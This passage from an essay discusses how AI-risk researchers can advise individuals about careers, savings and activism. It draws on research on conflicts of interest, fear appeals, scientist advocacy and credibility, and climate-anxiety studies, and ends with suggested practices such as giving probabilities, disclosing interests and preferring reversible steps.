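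An adviser with a conflict of interest may still give good advice. Someone who thinks safety work is valuable will naturally want more people to do it and more money to fund it. The conflict is more serious when the adviser benefits even if the person fails, as a fellowship does when applications from people with no chance of getting in make it look popular to funders.

Disclosing a conflict of interest helps less than people might expect. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) asked people to estimate the value of a jar of coins, with help from advisers who had examined the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to compensate. A second opinion from someone with different interests would therefore protect the engineer more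 than the first adviser's disclosure.

### Options or a recommendation

The political scientist Roger Pielke described four roles for scientists in *The Honest Broker* (2007), and compared them to ways of helping a visitor who is looking for somewhere to eat. Roughly, they are:

- a pure scientist, who hands over research on nutrition
- a science arbiter, who answers factual questions about the restaurants
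- an issue advocate, who recommends one restaurant
- an honest broker, who provides a guide to all of them

An issue advocate would tell the engineer to leave the bank for a job in AI security. An honest broker would describe her options: applying for such jobs while still employed, staying and donating, pressing the bank to question its AI suppliers, writing to her legislator, or doing nothing. The broker would also explain what she would probably give up and achieve with each.

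Pielke thought the right role for scientists depended on the problem. When a tornado approaches, everyone in the building wants to survive, so knowing its path more or less settles what to do. In a dispute about abortion, more science won't produce agreement, because people want different things. Personal advice about AI risk looks more like the abortion dispute. Researchers disagree about what will happen, and two people who expect the same future may still disagree about how much of their family's security to risk for a small chance of preventing a disaster.

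This favours the honest broker, but that role has its own problems. The broker decides which options to include, and a list of ways to work on AI would mislead the engineer if it left out staying in her current job. Pielke also warned about scientists who push a particular choice while claiming only to report the facts. A researcher who conceals a strong preference for one option is doing something similar. The researcher could instead describe the options fairly and then, separately, say which one they would choose and why.

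### What frightening messages achieve

Psychologists call a message that uses danger to change people's behaviour a fear appeal. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined results from 127 articles and 27,372 people. The studies compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder one or none. On average, the frightening message moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour towards its recommendation by 0.29 standard deviations, so a typical person who saw it ended up closer to the recommendation than about 61% of the comparison group, where 50% would mean no effect.

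Fear appeals worked better when they assured people that they could carry out the recommended action or that it would work. The average effect was 0.43 with this assurance and 0.21 without it. In Norman Wong and Joseph Cappella's 2009 experiment with smokers, which is part of the analysis, a frightening message had no effect on intentions without the assurance (−0.01) and a large effect with it (0.81). Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

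These results support Forlini's complaint about warnings that come without suggestions. They also favour small, one-time requests, such as writing a letter, over a change of career, which takes months of repeated effort. The effect was 0.43 for things people do once, like getting vaccinated, and 0.21 for things they have to keep doing. Very frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones, although only 21 samples tested this and the margin of error was wide.

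A later analysis, *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022), suggests that fear appeals work better when they state that the recommended action works. They had an effect of 0.35 when they said this and 0.18 when they didn't address it. Encouraging people that they could take the action made almost no difference (0.29 with encouragement, 0.31 without). Most of these comparisons are between different studies, whose messages also differed in other ways.

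This is awkward for anyone giving advice about AI risk, because they often don't know whether the most persuasive claim they could make is true. A researcher can honestly tell the engineer that cancelling her chatbot is easy, but not that it will work. The evidence for contacting legislators is better, since phone calls made a measurable difference in the Michigan trial.

The subject of the message seems to matter too. Bigsby and Albarracín report an average effect of 0.52 for messages about vaccines, disease and weight, but only 0.06 for those about the environment. The environmental figure may be the better guide to AI, because people can't protect themselves from climate change or an AI catastrophe on their own, as they can from a disease by getting vaccinated.

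Even the larger effects may not last. For about four fifths of the samples in the 2015 analysis, the outcome was measured on the same day as the message. Only one of the 54 articles covered in *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* measured what people did, and in that one the fear appeal made no difference to how many got a tetanus vaccine. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a continuing dispute in which critics say such messages make people defensive and work only in very rare cases.

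### Whether advocacy costs researchers trust

Many scientists avoid advocacy because they fear losing credibility. In 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues tested whether advocacy has this effect. They showed more than 1,200 American adults the biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dave Wilson, and one of six Facebook posts by him, ranging from a report of recent evidence to a call for a specific policy. In The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*, a member of the team writes that Wilson's credibility suffered only when he called for more nuclear power plants. Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests* reports that even then it fell only slightly. Kotcher told The Scientist, in *The Science of Science Advocacy*, that climate scientists had "considerable latitude" to advocate.

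A Facebook post is a mild form of advocacy, and the team didn't test rallies, civil disobedience or support for a political party. Still, *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (2025) reports that, in a survey of 71,922 people, most respondents in most countries wanted scientists to engage more in policymaking.

Advocacy can even increase trust. *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists* (van Sebille, Weel and colleagues, 2026) tested two of Pielke's roles on 996 Dutch adults. Some read a factual article by a fictional professor about replacing garden tiles with plants. Others read a version in which he also urged everyone to get rid of their tiles. Readers found the professor more credible when he advocated, especially because he seemed to care more about society, but they were no more likely to feel called to action. In the advocacy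 version he also mentioned removing his own tiles, so readers may have been responding to his example.

Telling people how to live may be riskier than recommending a policy. *Don't Tell Me What to Do* (Palm, Bolsen and Kingsland, 2020) reports an online experiment on climate messages with 1,915 people. Recommending changes in personal behaviour made people less willing to reduce their own emissions or to support candidates who favoured climate action, and it reduced their trust in climate scientists. Climate Matters' *When communication meets reactance* describes a 2026 study by Bilfinger and colleagues that offers a possible explanation. People felt that appeals to change their own behaviour threatened their autonomy more than messages about policy did, and they responded with anger and counterarguments.

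The Dutch readers didn't react this way, perhaps because removing a few tiles is cheap and uncontroversial, unlike leaving a job at a bank. A researcher who calls for regulation in public and gives career advice only to people who ask would probably provoke less resentment.

### Whether advisers have to live by their warnings

The psychologist Paul Bloom heard a computer scientist tell a festival audience that there was a 99% chance AI would make humanity extinct within about ten years. Bloom asked him afterwards whether he was saving for retirement or for his children's education, and the scientist avoided the question. Bloom suspected the man's beliefs had no effect on how he lived. The economists Bryan Caplan and Tyler Cowen have similarly challenged people who predict catastrophe to back their predictions with money.

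How fair this is depends on the probability the person gives. In the earlier model of retirement saving, someone who is certain to need the money should save 40% of their pay. Someone with a 10% chance of never needing it should save 37.5%, which no observer would notice. Someone with a 99% chance should save less than 1%. Bloom's question was therefore a good one for that speaker, but it would show nothing about a researcher who puts the risk at 10%.

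Even when people give high estimates of the risk, ordinary saving is weak evidence that they are insincere, because they may do it out of habit or to reassure a spouse. Suppose 60% of sincere pessimists go on saving normally, compared with 90% of people who are exaggerating. A listener who was 80% confident that an advocate was sincere should still be about 73% confident after learning that the advocate saves normally. An advocate who has emptied a pension account has proved that they believe the forecast, but the forecast may still be wrong.

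In 2017 Yudkowsky accepted a bet in which Caplan paid him $100 and he agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't wiped out humanity by the start of 2030. The bet is effectively a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation, which Yudkowsky repays only if people survive. An ordinary loan due in 2030 would also go unpaid if everyone had died by then, so someone who could borrow at a lower rate would have no financial reason to take the bet, however likely they thought extinction was. $200 is also a small price for a reputation for consistency, so accepting the bet doesn't prove much about what Yudkowsky believes.

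Audiences care whether advisers follow their own advice. In *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support*, Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019) asked 3,646 Americans to read about a climate researcher who gives a talk urging people to use less energy. In one version he admits to having a large house and a high energy bill, and in the other he has a modest home and a low bill. On a scale from −1 to +1, his average credibility was 0.07 with the high bill and 0.51 with the low one. The high bill also reduced support for most of the policies he recommended by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale. Attari and colleagues had found a similar credibility gap in 2016, with scores of 0.00 and 0.55.

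Part of the credibility gap comes from the measure itself, because one of its six questions is whether the researcher's behaviour matches his advice. That question could account for up to 0.33 of the 0.44-point difference, but it can't explain the loss of support for his policies. In a second experiment, the researcher lost much less credibility if he had since cut his own energy use.

Audiences don't necessarily judge researchers by the behavior that does the most damage. Behavioral Scientist's *No One's Perfect* notes that study participants cared more about a researcher's energy use at home than about his flights, although the flights added much more to his carbon footprint.

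The researcher in these experiments did not follow his own advice. An AI researcher would be doing the same if they told the public to boycott chatbots while paying for one, or urged engineers to refuse jobs at AI companies while working at one. They may have good reasons, but should expect to explain them. A researcher who warns about AI but tells people to keep saving is following their own advice if they save too.

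### Distress about AI

A warning can harm people who already believe it. One effective altruist sought counselling after shortening their AI timeline by about 20 years within a few months, and compared the experience to receiving a terminal diagnosis. Antidepressants helped. The person kept saving for retirement but spent more freely, threw more parties and moved into AI work.

Accounts like this show that the distress is real but not how common it is, because people who feel fine seldom write about it. Climate change offers a rough comparison. Caroline Hickman and colleagues (2021) surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries and found that 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change. More than 45% said their feelings about it affected their daily lives. The figures for AI could be quite different, because young people have heard about climate change since childhood,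 and many of them use AI every day and like it.

Having something to do, particularly with other people, may help someone who is anxious about a risk. Sarah Schwartz and colleagues (2022) studied 284 young adults in the United States and found that climate anxiety was less closely linked to depression among those who took part in collective action. They found no such difference for individual action. The results don't prove that joining a campaign protects anyone, because people who are already depressed may be less able to join.

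An adviser should be especially careful about recommending a new career as a cure for anxiety. In the earlier example, a six-month job search had an 89% chance of failing, and months of rejection would probably make an anxious person feel worse. Going to a local campaign group's monthly meeting is a safer first step.

### Advice that both sides could accept

People who disagree about whether researchers should give advice could still agree on how to give it well. The researcher could wait until the engineer asks, then start with probabilities. "I think there is a 15% chance of catastrophe in the next 20 years, and colleagues I respect think it is 1% or 60%" is more useful to the engineer than "we don't have long", because she can use the numbers in her own plans.

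Researchers who suggest a job or fellowship to someone should say how many people apply and how many succeed, or admit that nobody has published the figures. They should also say who pays them, whether they own shares in an AI company, and whether they gain anything if the person applies. Disclosure alone may not protect that person, so researchers could also give them the name of someone who disagrees.

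Reversible steps limit the damage if the advice is wrong. She can apply for jobs while still employed, and a student can take a leave of absence instead of dropping out. If she wants to save less, she could cut her retirement contributions from $10,000 to $5,000 for one year, as long as that still gets her employer's full $5,000 match. On the earlier assumptions, she would have about $22,000 less at retirement, a small fraction of what stopping for ten years would cost her.

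When a question is outside their field, researchers can refer the person asking to someone else. A financial planner can work out how long her savings would last, and a doctor or therapist can help if fear about AI is keeping her awake. Neither needs an opinion about AI timelines. The planner can calculate what would happen to the mortgage if she lost her job in two years, whether because of AI or an ordinary recession.

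People who favour restraint would want the researcher to stop there. Others would want the researcher to also say what they would do in her place, and she can always ask for that. The answer will be more useful if the researcher first asks about her mortgage, her child and what she is good at.
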